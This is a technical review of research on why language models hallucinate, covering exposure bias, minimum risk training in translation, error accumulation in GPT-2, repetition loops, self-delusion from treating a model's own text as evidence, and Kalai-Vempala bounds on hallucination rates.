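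Suppose a model samples two translations, a hallucination with a penalty of 0.9 and a decent translation with a penalty of 0.4. If it gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the risk is 0.75. Swapping the probabilities lowers the risk to 0.55, so training shifts probability toward the decent translation. Since the model generated both translations itself, it also learns from its own prefixes.

After this training, the hallucination rate in the unfamiliar domains fell from 35% to 29% for the first model and from 33% to 26% for the one with label smoothing. Raters judged 500 translations per system, and both reductions were statistically significant. BLEU scores on medical text barely changed. Wang and Sennrich did not report a new hallucination rate for medical text, but the earlier rate of 1–2% left little room to improve.

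Some of the improvement came from more accurate translation. For a German sentence meaning "We found him", the teacher-forced model had written "Do not pass it", and the retrained one wrote "We have found it." But the Koran verse that had become a warning about driving and machines came out as "Do not apply to dleugner", where "dleugner" is a garbled form of the German word for a denier. This output no longer counts as a hallucination because it isn't fluent. Wang and Sennrich still preferred it to a complete hallucination because the garbled word at least corresponds to one in the source sentence.

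### After a wrong opening

Wang and Sennrich also studied why a translation that starts badly stays bad. For source sentences from the unfamiliar domains, they recorded the probability the model gave each token of the correct translation. They then did the same for "distractors", random sentences of the same length from the medical test set. At each position, the model was given the distractor's earlier words as its prefix.

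The teacher-forced model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave an irrelevant medical sentence about the same probability, so a wrong sentence was at almost no further disadvantage once the model had begun it. Minimum risk training raised the probability of later tokens in both kinds of sentence, but more in the correct ones, which increased the disadvantage of continuing a wrong sentence.

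With medical source sentences, the later tokens followed a similar pattern, but the model gave the correct opening a much higher probability than the distractor's. So the model relied too heavily on its prefix in both settings, though it usually began correctly when the source sentence was familiar. This suggests that domain shift causes the first error and reliance on the prefix causes the later ones.

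The distractors were human sentences, however, so this weakness doesn't come from odd phrasing in the model's own output. Teacher forcing never provides a prefix that translates a different source sentence, and a person who typed such a prefix could mislead the model in the same way. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also pointed out that Wang and Sennrich had inferred the over-reliance without measuring it directly, and proposed a way to measure how much each prediction draws on the source and on the translation so far.

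The distractor result helps explain the old puzzle of why beam search often produces worse translations when it keeps more candidates, even though it then finds more probable ones. Beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial translations at each step and outputs the one with the best final score. When $k$ is large, a hallucination can stay among the candidates despite its improbable first tokens, and then score higher than the correct translation because its later tokens are so probable.

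| Hallucinations in unfamiliar domains | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 4 | $k$ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| with minimum risk training | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Teacher forcing and label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| with minimum risk training | 24% | 26% | 32% |

Minimum risk training lowered the hallucination rate in all six comparisons, but raters judged only 200 translations per system at beam sizes $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 50, so a difference of three or four points at those sizes could be due to chance. Beam size had a larger effect than minimum risk training. Widening the beam from 1 to 50 raised the rate by 12 points for the model with label smoothing, while minimum risk training never lowered the rate by more than seven points.

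### A cure that changes two things

Exposure bias may not have caused the hallucinations that minimum risk training removed, because the method makes two changes at once. It includes the model's own predictions in training, and it optimises the evaluation score directly. The 2015 paper gave both changes as reasons for using the method. A fluent sentence about the wrong subject shares few word sequences with the reference, so minimum risk training penalises the whole sentence heavily, while teacher forcing never scores a whole translation. The new penalty might have taught the model to pay more attention to the source even if conditioning on its own words had done no harm.

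A cleaner experiment would change the prefixes but keep the same token-by-token loss. One simple way to do this, considered in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions*, is to randomly drop words from the true translation that the model reads during training.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. About four in five of the hallucinations remained, which suggests that exposure bias was a minor cause. But each model had already been trained with teacher forcing, and minimum risk training may not have undone the effects. Wang and Sennrich claimed only that exposure bias was "partially to blame". They also cited a 2018 study by Wu and colleagues, who thought researchers had overstated the role of error propagation in translation and attributed some of the drop in accuracy late in a sentence to linguistic features.

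### Human prefixes in place of the model's own

Drift should be easier to detect in free generation than in translation, because a model writing freely has no source sentence to help it recover. He, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for such drift in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, the final version of their prefix-swapping study, and found very little.

They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of a collection of Wikipedia articles and kept the other half for comparison. The model received the first 20 tokens of a real article, then a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens that either came from a human or was its own, and wrote 20 more. Their second measure, alongside the next-word comparison described earlier, was

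$$\text{quality ratio} = \frac{\text{score of continuations after human prefixes}}{\text{score of continuations after the model's own prefixes}}$$

The ratio measured with BLEU was 0.998 for prefixes of 20 tokens and 1.003 for prefixes of 100. Four of the five scores stayed about as flat. The exception, a measure of diversity, rose slightly but fairly steadily from 1.002 to 1.010.

Human raters also found little difference in quality. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave continuations 3.61 after 60 tokens of human text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of model text. The gap was larger, about 3%, for how well a continuation fitted its context, but a flawed context is harder to fit. Neither gap clearly grew with length.

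The measures did respond to badly damaged prefixes. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a human prefix, the BLEU ratio rose to between 1.06 and 1.11, and one measure of error in the next-word probabilities almost doubled. Replacing 30% of the words at random reduced quality by about 10%. They then let the model write for a while after a damaged prefix before scoring it, and the longer it wrote, the smaller the loss in quality. They suggested that this "self-recovery" keeps exposure bias from building up. The model returned to normal-looking prose after scrambled words, which is different from retracting a false statement.

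He and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect a small effect. The prefixes a model writes most often tend to be those it has seen most often in training, and it has probably learned to continue those better. Suppose texts have two letters, and people begin half of them with A and half with B. A model begins with A 90% of the time, and its prediction of the second letter is off by 0.4 after A but perfect after B. Its average error is 0.2 on human prefixes and 0.36 on its own, a ratio of 1.8. Teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a model. If the model has learned B's continuations better, its training data probably contained more texts that begin with B, so it should write B more often too. This argument is weaker for long texts, where a model can reach prefixes that appear nowhere in its training data.

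A low ratio doesn't mean a model is good. He and colleagues note that a model which ignores its prefix and picks each word by overall frequency would easily pass their test. They also tested ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing, against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from human text. ScratchGAN mostly predicted better from its own text than from human text, but its developers acknowledged that it performed worse overall than a conventionally trained model.

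Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, had reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. Their models completed sentences less well as the beginning they were given got longer, especially if it came from text outside the training set. Xu and colleagues took this as evidence of exposure bias. But people had written all of those beginnings, and He and colleagues objected that the test measures the gap between seen and unseen text, not the effect of a model's own words.

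### Accumulated error in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues tested the regret bounds they had taken from imitation learning on the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from OpenAI with 117 million parameters. They gave it the first 50 tokens of passages from Wikipedia and let it continue until the passage reached 512 tokens. For the ideal writer they used a copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia text. At each position they compared the log-probabilities of the two models, and they added up the gaps. Their main measure is

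$$\text{excess error}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,\varepsilon(l)}{l\,\varepsilon(l)} \times 100\%$$

where $R(l)$ is the total gap over the first $l$ tokens when GPT-2 continues its own text, and $\varepsilon(l)$ is the average gap per token when it reads human text. If errors didn't compound, the excess would be zero at every length. Instead it grew almost in a straight line, which means that the total error grew nearly with the square of the length.

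This is better evidence of compounding than the widening gap in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, because a constant extra error per token would give a constant percentage here. *DistillLens* (2026) still uses a version of the measure, applying it to small models trained to imitate larger ones, where the larger model is the actual target of imitation.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the excess. The caption of its graph reports over 70% more errors for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but the table of results lists 60.96%. The highest figure in the table is 69.72%, for beam search, and the four methods that choose tokens partly at random range from 24.75% to 48.71%. The table's figures are better to use because they are more precise and cover every method.

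Even at 61%, GPT-2 accumulated only 1.61 times the error it would have had without compounding, whereas the quadratic bound allows several hundred times as much for a text of this length. "Near-quadratic" describes the shape of the error curve, which at 512 tokens was still much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one.

The experiment also supported Arora and colleagues' distrust of perplexity. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with GPT-2's error on human text, but only 0.40 with its error per token on text GPT-2 had generated.

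### How both results can hold

The two groups used different models, measures and text lengths. The comparison below uses He and colleagues' next-word test rather than their quality scores, because the test is closer to Arora and colleagues' measure.

| | He and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A 4-layer transformer trained on a larger one's output | GPT-2, before any extra training on Wikipedia |
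| Stand-in for the human writer | The larger transformer | GPT-2 after extra training on Wikipedia |
| Longest text | 100-token prefix | 512 tokens |
| Measure of error | Bounded distance at one position | Unbounded log-probability gap, summed |
| Choice of tokens | Random sampling | Six methods |
| Extra error on own text | About 1–2% | 25–70% |

Differences in decoding explain part of the disagreement. People don't always write the most probable word, so greedy decoding produces unusual text even when the model's probabilities are good. The fairest comparison is with plain random sampling, which He and colleagues mainly used. Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39% with that method.

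Length also explains some of the difference. He and colleagues stopped at 100 tokens. If the excess grew linearly to 39% at about 500 tokens, it was only about 8% over the first 100.

The choice of distance matters too. Suppose the ideal writer gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.0001. That word adds 0.69 to the log-probability gap and about 0.05 to total variation, one of the bounded distances that He and colleagues used. If the model's probability falls to one in ten million, the word's contribution to the log-probability gap doubles, while its contribution to total variation barely changes. A few words to which the model wrongly assigns almost no probability can therefore dominate the log-probability gap with little effect on total variation.

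The two studies also used different stand-ins for the human writer. He and colleagues trained their small model on text written by the larger model, so their stand-in was the true source of the training data. Arora and colleagues compared GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, with a model specialized in Wikipedia text. Some of the excess they measured may come from GPT-2 drifting out of Wikipedia's style and into one it learned well in training, which is closer to a difference in domain than to exposure bias. In both studies, the stand-in may also poorly predict how a person would continue strange machine-written text.

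Arora and colleagues' own results contain a hint of this. The lowest excess, 24.75%, came from a setting that makes token choices more random than sampling from the model's own probabilities would. They conjecture that the randomness keeps the model away from the contexts in which it degenerates. Another possibility is that GPT-2 and its close relative make similarly vague predictions after odd text, which would shrink the gap between them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

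The result from He and colleagues is good evidence that sampled text of ordinary paragraph length did little damage to the next few words. The result from Arora and colleagues makes it likely that the damage grows over longer passages and under greedy decoding, though it is unclear how much of it is due to teacher forcing.

### Repetitive loops

GPT-2 often repeated a phrase endlessly under greedy decoding. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, prompted the model with 50 tokens of web text. About 93% of the greedy continuations ended in a loop, compared with under 1% of randomly sampled ones.

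The researchers reasoned that if exposure bias causes the loops, GPT-2 should make mistakes before a loop begins, and those mistakes should put it in a state that its training text did not produce. To check for early mistakes, they compared 50 passages that GPT-2 wrote before looping with the real text. They correctly identified GPT-2's version 78% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

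For the other condition, they examined hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes internally for each token. They counted how many hidden states from real text lay close to those from GPT-2's own text. Under greedy decoding, the count fell quickly as the text got longer, so GPT-2's hidden states were becoming less like those from real text. Under random sampling it fell only slightly, which fits what He and colleagues found.

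Both conditions held, but Chiang and Chen described them as necessary but not sufficient, and concluded only that exposure bias was probably a partial cause. Another of their experiments suggests a different mechanism. They took ordinary opening sentences from human-written articles, placed them after unrelated text, and measured how closely GPT-2's continuation copied them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap was 0.15 when the sentence appeared once, 0.33 when it appeared twice, and 0.49 for three times.

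So a human sentence can start a loop if someone repeats it. GPT-2 may handle such text badly because people seldom write the same sentence three times in a row. But when they do, as in a song or a faulty web page, a fourth copy is a reasonable prediction. The model may therefore be continuing a pattern in its prefix as it learned to do in training, and the loop may start because its own output happened to contain that pattern.

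### Plausible text and true text

These text-generation studies measured probabilities, shared phrases, repetition, and human impressions of quality and fit, but none measured whether the model's claims were true. Arora and colleagues suggested that accumulated error would lead to hallucination, but they tested its relation to repetition and variety of vocabulary. Their example output from the setting with the lowest excess error includes General Grant's arrest at a "Battle of Camp Amish", which never took place. The models were also far smaller than today's and had no later training as assistants, so their error rates are weak evidence about a current chatbot.

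A sample from He and colleagues shows how much their scores could miss. The model was given the opening of an article about "Angel of Death", the first track on Slayer's 1986 album *Reign in Blood*. In its continuation, it assigned the song to a nonexistent 2004 album and later added that the single came out in June 2005. The second date fits the first, so the first error may have led to the second. But when the model was given 100 tokens of the real article, including the correct album and year, it immediately named a 1992 compilation that Slayer never released. Exposure bias cannot have caused that error, because all the text before it was written by humans.

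## The view that a model mistakes its own text for evidence

Training teaches a language model to continue text as though an informed author had written every word. A biographer who writes that someone was born in Lyon has presumably checked, but when the model generates the same sentence, the city may be a guess. The model then continues as though the guess were reliable. If that is why models hallucinate, their own text can lead to further errors even when it looks exactly like human text, which exposure bias can't explain.

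### News from an informed author

A blogger who writes about language models gave an informal version of this view, using an invented example. A document opens with a Princeton physicist describing a distinguished career in an obscure field and naming the field's leading simulation method. A reader who has never heard of the field can still infer that the physicist will keep treating this method as the best, and that it probably is the best. Both inferences help predict the rest of the document, so training rewards a model for making them.

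The same habit causes errors during generation. If the model has learned nothing about the field and writes the opening itself, it makes up the name of the method, then predicts the next words as if the physicist had reported that name.

The blogger argues that later training makes this worse. Developers tune chat models to give good answers, which in effect makes the model continue a document written by an ideal expert on the user's question. A reliable author's statements are stronger evidence than an unreliable author's, so the model gives its own inventions more weight. An ideal expert would also have known the answer from the start, and so would have no reason to write "I was wrong, it's actually Q". The blogger offers this as one reason chat models sound overconfident and rarely revise their answers. Another reason is that annotators who want to teach a model to admit ignorance must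 find out what the model knows, as well as what is true.

One commenter asked whether expertise matters. High-quality text rarely contains corrections, so a model that imitates it will rarely correct itself. This simpler explanation doesn't require the model to infer anything false about the world, and it implies that adding corrections to the training text should help. Another commenter objected that a professor may be promoting their own method, and that outsiders can't easily check which method is best. The blogger accepted this as a flaw in the example. The objection also limits the argument, because a model trained on unreliable authors would learn to trust them less.

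Another comment cited a published example of reasoning by o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. In it, o1 begins a sentence that depends on the degree of an expression, then stops to work out the degree. A model imitating a confident document would have filled in a number.

### Observing a choice and making one

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues formalized the idea mathematically in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

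Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that someone opens. Each box holds the prize half the time, so the model gives each choice a probability of ½. Once it has seen the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. But if the model makes the choice, it picks a box at random and then applies the same rule, so it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked. The correct probability is still ½. The two cases call for different calculations:

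$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(a)} \qquad\qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The left-hand formula treats the choice as an observation. The expert's choice depended on $\theta$, so it is evidence about $\theta$. The right-hand formula treats the choice as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, because the model chose without access to $\theta$ and its choice is not evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues use the term "self-delusion" for the error of applying the left-hand formula to one's own actions.

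Another of their examples shows that self-delusion can survive contrary evidence. A player repeatedly chooses among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model treats its own choice of a machine as the expert's, its odds that this machine is the best rise sixfold (0.6 against 0.1). A loss should cut those odds to a third (0.25 against 0.75). The net effect is to double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in a machine each time it plays it and loses. Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs of a model of this kind, and in two of them it settled on the wrong machine. In all three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best one.

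In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are interventions. The hidden variable is whatever the writers of the training text knew that the model can't see, such as a fact they had looked up. An ordinary language model treats the user's words and its own the same way. Ortega and colleagues add that this identical treatment matters little when the visible text already reveals most of what the writer knew.

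### Lyon or Lille

Suppose a corpus contains biographies of 1,000 people, half born in Lyon and half in Lille. The biographers always know the birthplace, and each biography names it and later adds a matching detail: a childhood by the Rhône for Lyon, or one near the Belgian border for Lille. The model can't tell these people apart and has learned only that each city is equally likely. If it writes its own biography of each person, the expected counts are as follows.

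| Birthplace | Biographers write "Lyon" | Biographers write "Lille" | Model writes "Lyon" | Model writes "Lille" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 500 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Lille | 0 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The totals are the same for the biographers and the model. The later details match too, because the model always follows "Lyon" with the Rhône and "Lille" with the border, as the biographers do. The model's text has exactly the corpus's distribution when averaged over people it can't tell apart, so exposure bias is zero, yet half of its biographies are false. The shift is in how the text relates to the facts, and measuring the text alone can't detect it.

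Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning assumes an expert whose choices depend on a state the learner also sees. These biographers rely on a fact that is missing from the model's prefix, so the guarantee doesn't cover this case.

After the model writes "Lyon", the probability it gives to a childhood by the Rhône rises from ½ to 1. That would be right if a biographer had written "Lyon". But the model wrote it, so the chance that the person came from Lyon is still ½.

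The wrong city can't come from treating "Lyon" as evidence, because the model has not yet written "Lyon". This first error comes from ignorance, combined with a style of writing in which nobody says "Lyon or Lille". The forum post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* explains that an imitator that knows less than the expert behaves as if it had drawn the missing fact at random and then observed it. The imitator also asks for information only as often as the expert did, although it needs more. The false childhood by the Rhône comes later, and there the model does treat its own text as evidence.

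Simply removing the update would make the biographies worse. If the model wrote "Lyon" and then gave both childhoods even odds, half of its biographies would contradict themselves, and only a quarter would be entirely true instead of half. To do better, the model would have to express doubt, which the biographers never did.

Ortega and colleagues propose having an expert who knows the hidden fact supply the right next words after whatever the model has written. When the model writes "Lyon", the expert would correct it half the time, so the model would learn how weak its own "Lyon" is as evidence. Recorded text can't provide this training, because if the model writes "Lyon" where the record has "Lille", the rest of the record no longer fits, and a record that does have "Lyon" is about someone else. The procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger helps less as a learner comes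 to match the expert's predictions exactly, while self-delusion remains however much data the model has.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested a related remedy on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of the last five switches changed from game to game. A small transformer learned from games played by experts who knew each code, so it came to predict that the lock would open once the last switches had moved, even if it had moved them by guesswork. Training on the model's own attempts, with failures marked as failures, cut the gap between the predicted and true chances of success from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had largely stopped treating its guesses as if they came from an expert who knew the code. It still had no access to the codes, and the share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

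### Where the effect should disappear

If the prompt gives the person's birthplace, or the model reliably recalls it from training, the biographer had no relevant information that the model lacks. Writing "Lyon" then adds no false evidence.

A model's own text can also be real evidence if producing it involved useful work. A model that can't multiply 17 by 24 in one step may be able to write 340 for 17 × 20, then 68 for 17 × 4, and add them to get 408. It should be more confident in 408 after writing the intermediate results because they depended on the numbers in the question, whereas "Lyon" in the biography did not depend on where the person was born. For the same reason, it was sensible for o1 to pause and calculate the degree rather than fill in a number.

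Having a person reword the model's false claim would help distinguish this view from exposure bias. If the model is using the claim as evidence, the later errors should remain. Wang and Sennrich's distractors fit this prediction, because they misled the translator even though people had written them. A model that imitates its training text more closely should also have less exposure bias, but it should not write fewer false biographies.

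Some results fit both this view and the distribution-shift explanation. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studied learners that imitated better-informed experts in simulated control tasks. Learners trained only on recordings of the expert did worse when they could see their own past actions, which they tended to repeat. Learners that practised on their own behaviour used the same history to work out what the expert had known. Treating past actions as the expert's would explain the repetition, but an unfamiliar history of actions could also have confused the learners.

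*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) examined prompts to which a model sometimes gave a true answer and sometimes a false one. The true and false answers diverged at the first generated token. Copying internal activity from a false run into a true one made the answer false in 87.5% of cases at one layer, while copying from a true run into a false one corrected the answer in only 33.3% at another layer. The paper infers that the model had learned the fact, since it could produce the right answer from the same prompt. But the model in the Lyon example also produces the right answer half the time, though it has learned nothing about the person. The difference between the two percentages suggests that something besides evidence is involved, because in that example "Lyon" and "Lille" affect what follows equally.

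### Do models trust their own text more?

In the basic version of the view, a model makes a mistake even if it gives its own guess no more weight than someone else's report, because the guess adds no new information. Giving its own text extra weight would be an additional effect, which the blogger's argument about expert personas might explain.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the basic version in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". The second prompt also included advice from a fictitious second model. This advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out. Across all kinds of advice,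 Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer and 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid it.

The cases with blanked-out advice are the most informative, because Gemma received no new information in them. When its first answer was hidden, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. When the answer was visible, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence was too high by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is similar to a model becoming certain that the answer is Lyon after writing "Lyon".

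Simple copying doesn't explain the result. When Kumaran and colleagues planted a wrong answer as Gemma's own in an easy task about even numbers, Gemma switched away from it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. The bias was about as strong when they invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt, so that no fact was hidden. This counts against the strictest form of the view, but Gemma got only 76% of these questions right, so it was still uncertain about information in the prompt. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* argues that such uncertainty has the same effect as a missing fact if the expert could have worked out the answer and the model can't.

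A result from Kumaran and colleagues poses a bigger difficulty for this view. When they told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size, it departed from that answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference. A model that treats every claim in its prefix as a report should have moved toward this answer too. They conclude that the bias comes from the model's drive to stay consistent with its own answer.

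In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) found the opposite with worked answers. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, first solved a multiple-choice question and then received a note naming a wrong option. Repeating its correct solution before the note removed most of the note's effect, whether Ni presented the solution as the model's own or as another participant's. Wrong solutions influenced the model just as strongly. A note giving only the right answer corrected 80% of wrong answers without the model's first solution, but only 23% when Ni repeated it. A worked solution contains reasons as well as a conclusion, which may be why its author mattered less here than in Kumaran and colleagues' test. The two tests also used different models, and *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that the influence of earlier answers depends on the model, its later training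 and its system prompt.

Changing only the stated author of a text can show whether authorship matters in itself. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, gave seven models arguments for wrong options on questions the models had answered correctly. The models abandoned the right answer 48.7% of the time on average when the argument was anonymous, and 55.7% when it was labelled as the model's own writing from an earlier session. The rate rose for every model, by 0.5 to 18.7 percentage points. Exposure bias can't explain the rise, since the argument was identical in both conditions. However, the comparison was with an unnamed author, so naming any source might have had some effect.

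*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that, on moral questions, models stood by a position more often when the prompt called it their own earlier judgment than when it attributed the same position to another AI. The gap was 31 to 74 percentage points in older models and 5 to 27 in newer ones, and most of the effect came from the word "your". An earlier moral judgment provides little evidence about an unknown fact, so this looks more like a habit of consistency than a mistaken inference from evidence.

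A sum like 1 + 1 also leaves little room for a hidden fact. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors, some as simple as "The answer is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error moves from the user's message to the reply. For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Part of this may reflect the conversation format, because a model is expected to respond to a user's wrong answer but can naturally stop after giving its own.

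Tsui traces the blind spot mainly to the training text. In the usual collections of example answers for chat models, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training one model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. This supports the commenter's suggestion that models rarely correct themselves because the text they imitate rarely contains corrections.

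## The view that some facts cannot be learned from the training text

In the 1,000 biographies example, the model gets half of the birthplaces wrong because it lacks information that the biographers had. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calculated how often missing information of this kind must lead to false statements. That rate depends mainly on the training text, regardless of the model's design, and does not depend on exposure bias.

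### Facts that follow no rule

Kalai and Vempala separate systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic because a model can learn how to compare numbers and apply the rule to a pair it has never seen. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. No rule leads to this fact, so a model can't learn it unless it appears in the training text. The model can still learn that people write sentences like this. This helps a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model generates such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them will be false.

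How many false statements a model writes about facts such as people's birthdays depends on how many of those facts its training text missed. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates this from the training text alone. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 notices that each give one person's birthday, and 200 of them concern someone who appears in no other notice. Each of those 200 would have concerned someone new if it had arrived after the other 999, so the next notice from the same source has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new.

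A model that imitates this source well will also write about new people roughly 20% of the time. It has no information about their birthdays, so it picks one of 365 dates and is nearly always wrong. Of 1,000 birthday statements it writes, about 200 will be false.

Kalai and Vempala proved a general version of this claim for calibrated models. They call a model calibrated if each group of statements to which it gives the same probability makes up the same share of its output as of the source's text. Such a model hallucinates arbitrary facts at a rate that is at least roughly the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The proof assumes that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that the training text gives no reason to believe one unseen statement over another.

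Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts can appear only once even in a collection as large as the web. They say that developers remove duplicates from their training text, and that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears once however large the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings, for example, are full of details that nobody repeats elsewhere.

### From writing statements to judging them

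Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They first observe that a model that writes only valid statements must, in effect, be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. So if telling them apart is hard, a model will make errors when it writes.

To make this precise, they divide all plausible statements into a valid set $V$ and a set of errors $E$. They then imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are random picks from $E$. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, which is what each error would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The bound is

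$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

| Quantity | Meaning | Value for birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{err}$ | Chance that a statement the model writes is false | At least 19.5% |
| $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | Share of test items that the model labels wrongly | 10% |
| $\lvert V\rvert/\lvert E\rvert$ | Number of valid answers divided by number of wrong ones | 2/364, or 0.5% |
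| $\delta$ | For all statements above the threshold taken together, the gap between the model's probability and their share of the training text | 0 if the model is calibrated |

To prove this, suppose the model classifies a fraction $f$ of the errors as valid. Each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up more than $f$ of the model's output. Suppose the model also rejects valid statements that make up a share $m$ of the training text. It then gives statements below the threshold $1/|E|$ a total probability of at least $m - \delta$. Valid statements can account for very little of that, since there are at most $|V|$ of them with at most $1/|E|$ each, and the rest goes to errors. The error rate is therefore at least $f + m - |V|/|E| - \delta$, and $f + m$ is twice the misclassification rate because errors and valid statements each make up half the test.

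The calibration term $\delta$ should be small after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Suppose a model gives the statements above the threshold 70% of its probability, but they make up 80% of the training text. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the training loss. Training should therefore close the gap if the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment. A small $\delta$ doesn't require knowledge, since a model that gives every statement the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero.

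### The birthday example

Suppose again that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. If users' questions come from the same distribution as the text, about 20% of them concern people whose birthday is not in the training text. Nothing in the text depends on these missing dates, so we can treat them as drawn at random after training. For these people, the model has only a 50% chance of being right on the Is-It-Valid test. Even if it classifies every other item correctly, it gets half of the 20% wrong, which is 10% of all items.

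Doubling that gives 20%. Each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so subtracting the ratio of valid to wrong answers lowers the result by about half a percentage point. The full theorem also subtracts a margin for chance, $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With 100 million examples, the margin is 1.5 points and the minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million, the margin is 12 points and the minimum is about 8%.

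The people mentioned once are used only to estimate how many others the text has missed, and a model need not get their dates wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, describes a calibrated model that memorises every date it reads, including those it reads once, and picks uniformly at random among all dates for everyone else. Its error rate is at most about 20%, so the bound can hardly be improved.

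The bound is uninformative when there are few wrong answers. With only Lyon and Lille to choose from, and no option to abstain, $|V|/|E|$ is 1 and cancels everything else. For questions with one correct answer among $C$ choices, Kalai and colleagues prove a different bound:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

$\text{opt}$ is the lowest misclassification rate that any setting of the model's parameters can reach. If the model can't distinguish the people, $\text{opt}$ is ½ and at least half of the biographies are false, which agrees with the earlier count.

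This version also covers models that are too weak to use the text they were given. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two before it. After either "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of". If both openings are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

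### Hallucination without a shift

These bounds assume favorable conditions, in which the training text contains no errors, the questions resemble those in training, and a single date is a complete answer. When the model begins that answer, the prefix contains none of its own output. Hallucination can therefore occur without exposure bias or any other distribution shift.

Kalai and Vempala also reject the idea that training a model to predict one token at a time is enough to cause hallucination, because by the chain rule this is the same objective as training on whole documents. In the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, errors come from fitting the distribution of text as a whole. They don't attribute these errors to openings the model has no way to finish truthfully, such as "Adam Kalai was born on", and they note that people also produce one word at a time.

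Both papers make an exception for computational limits. Kalai and Vempala accept that these limits may cause transformers to hallucinate when they write one token at a time. This is consistent with Rohatgi and colleagues' finding that token-by-token training can select a poor model when a much better one is available.

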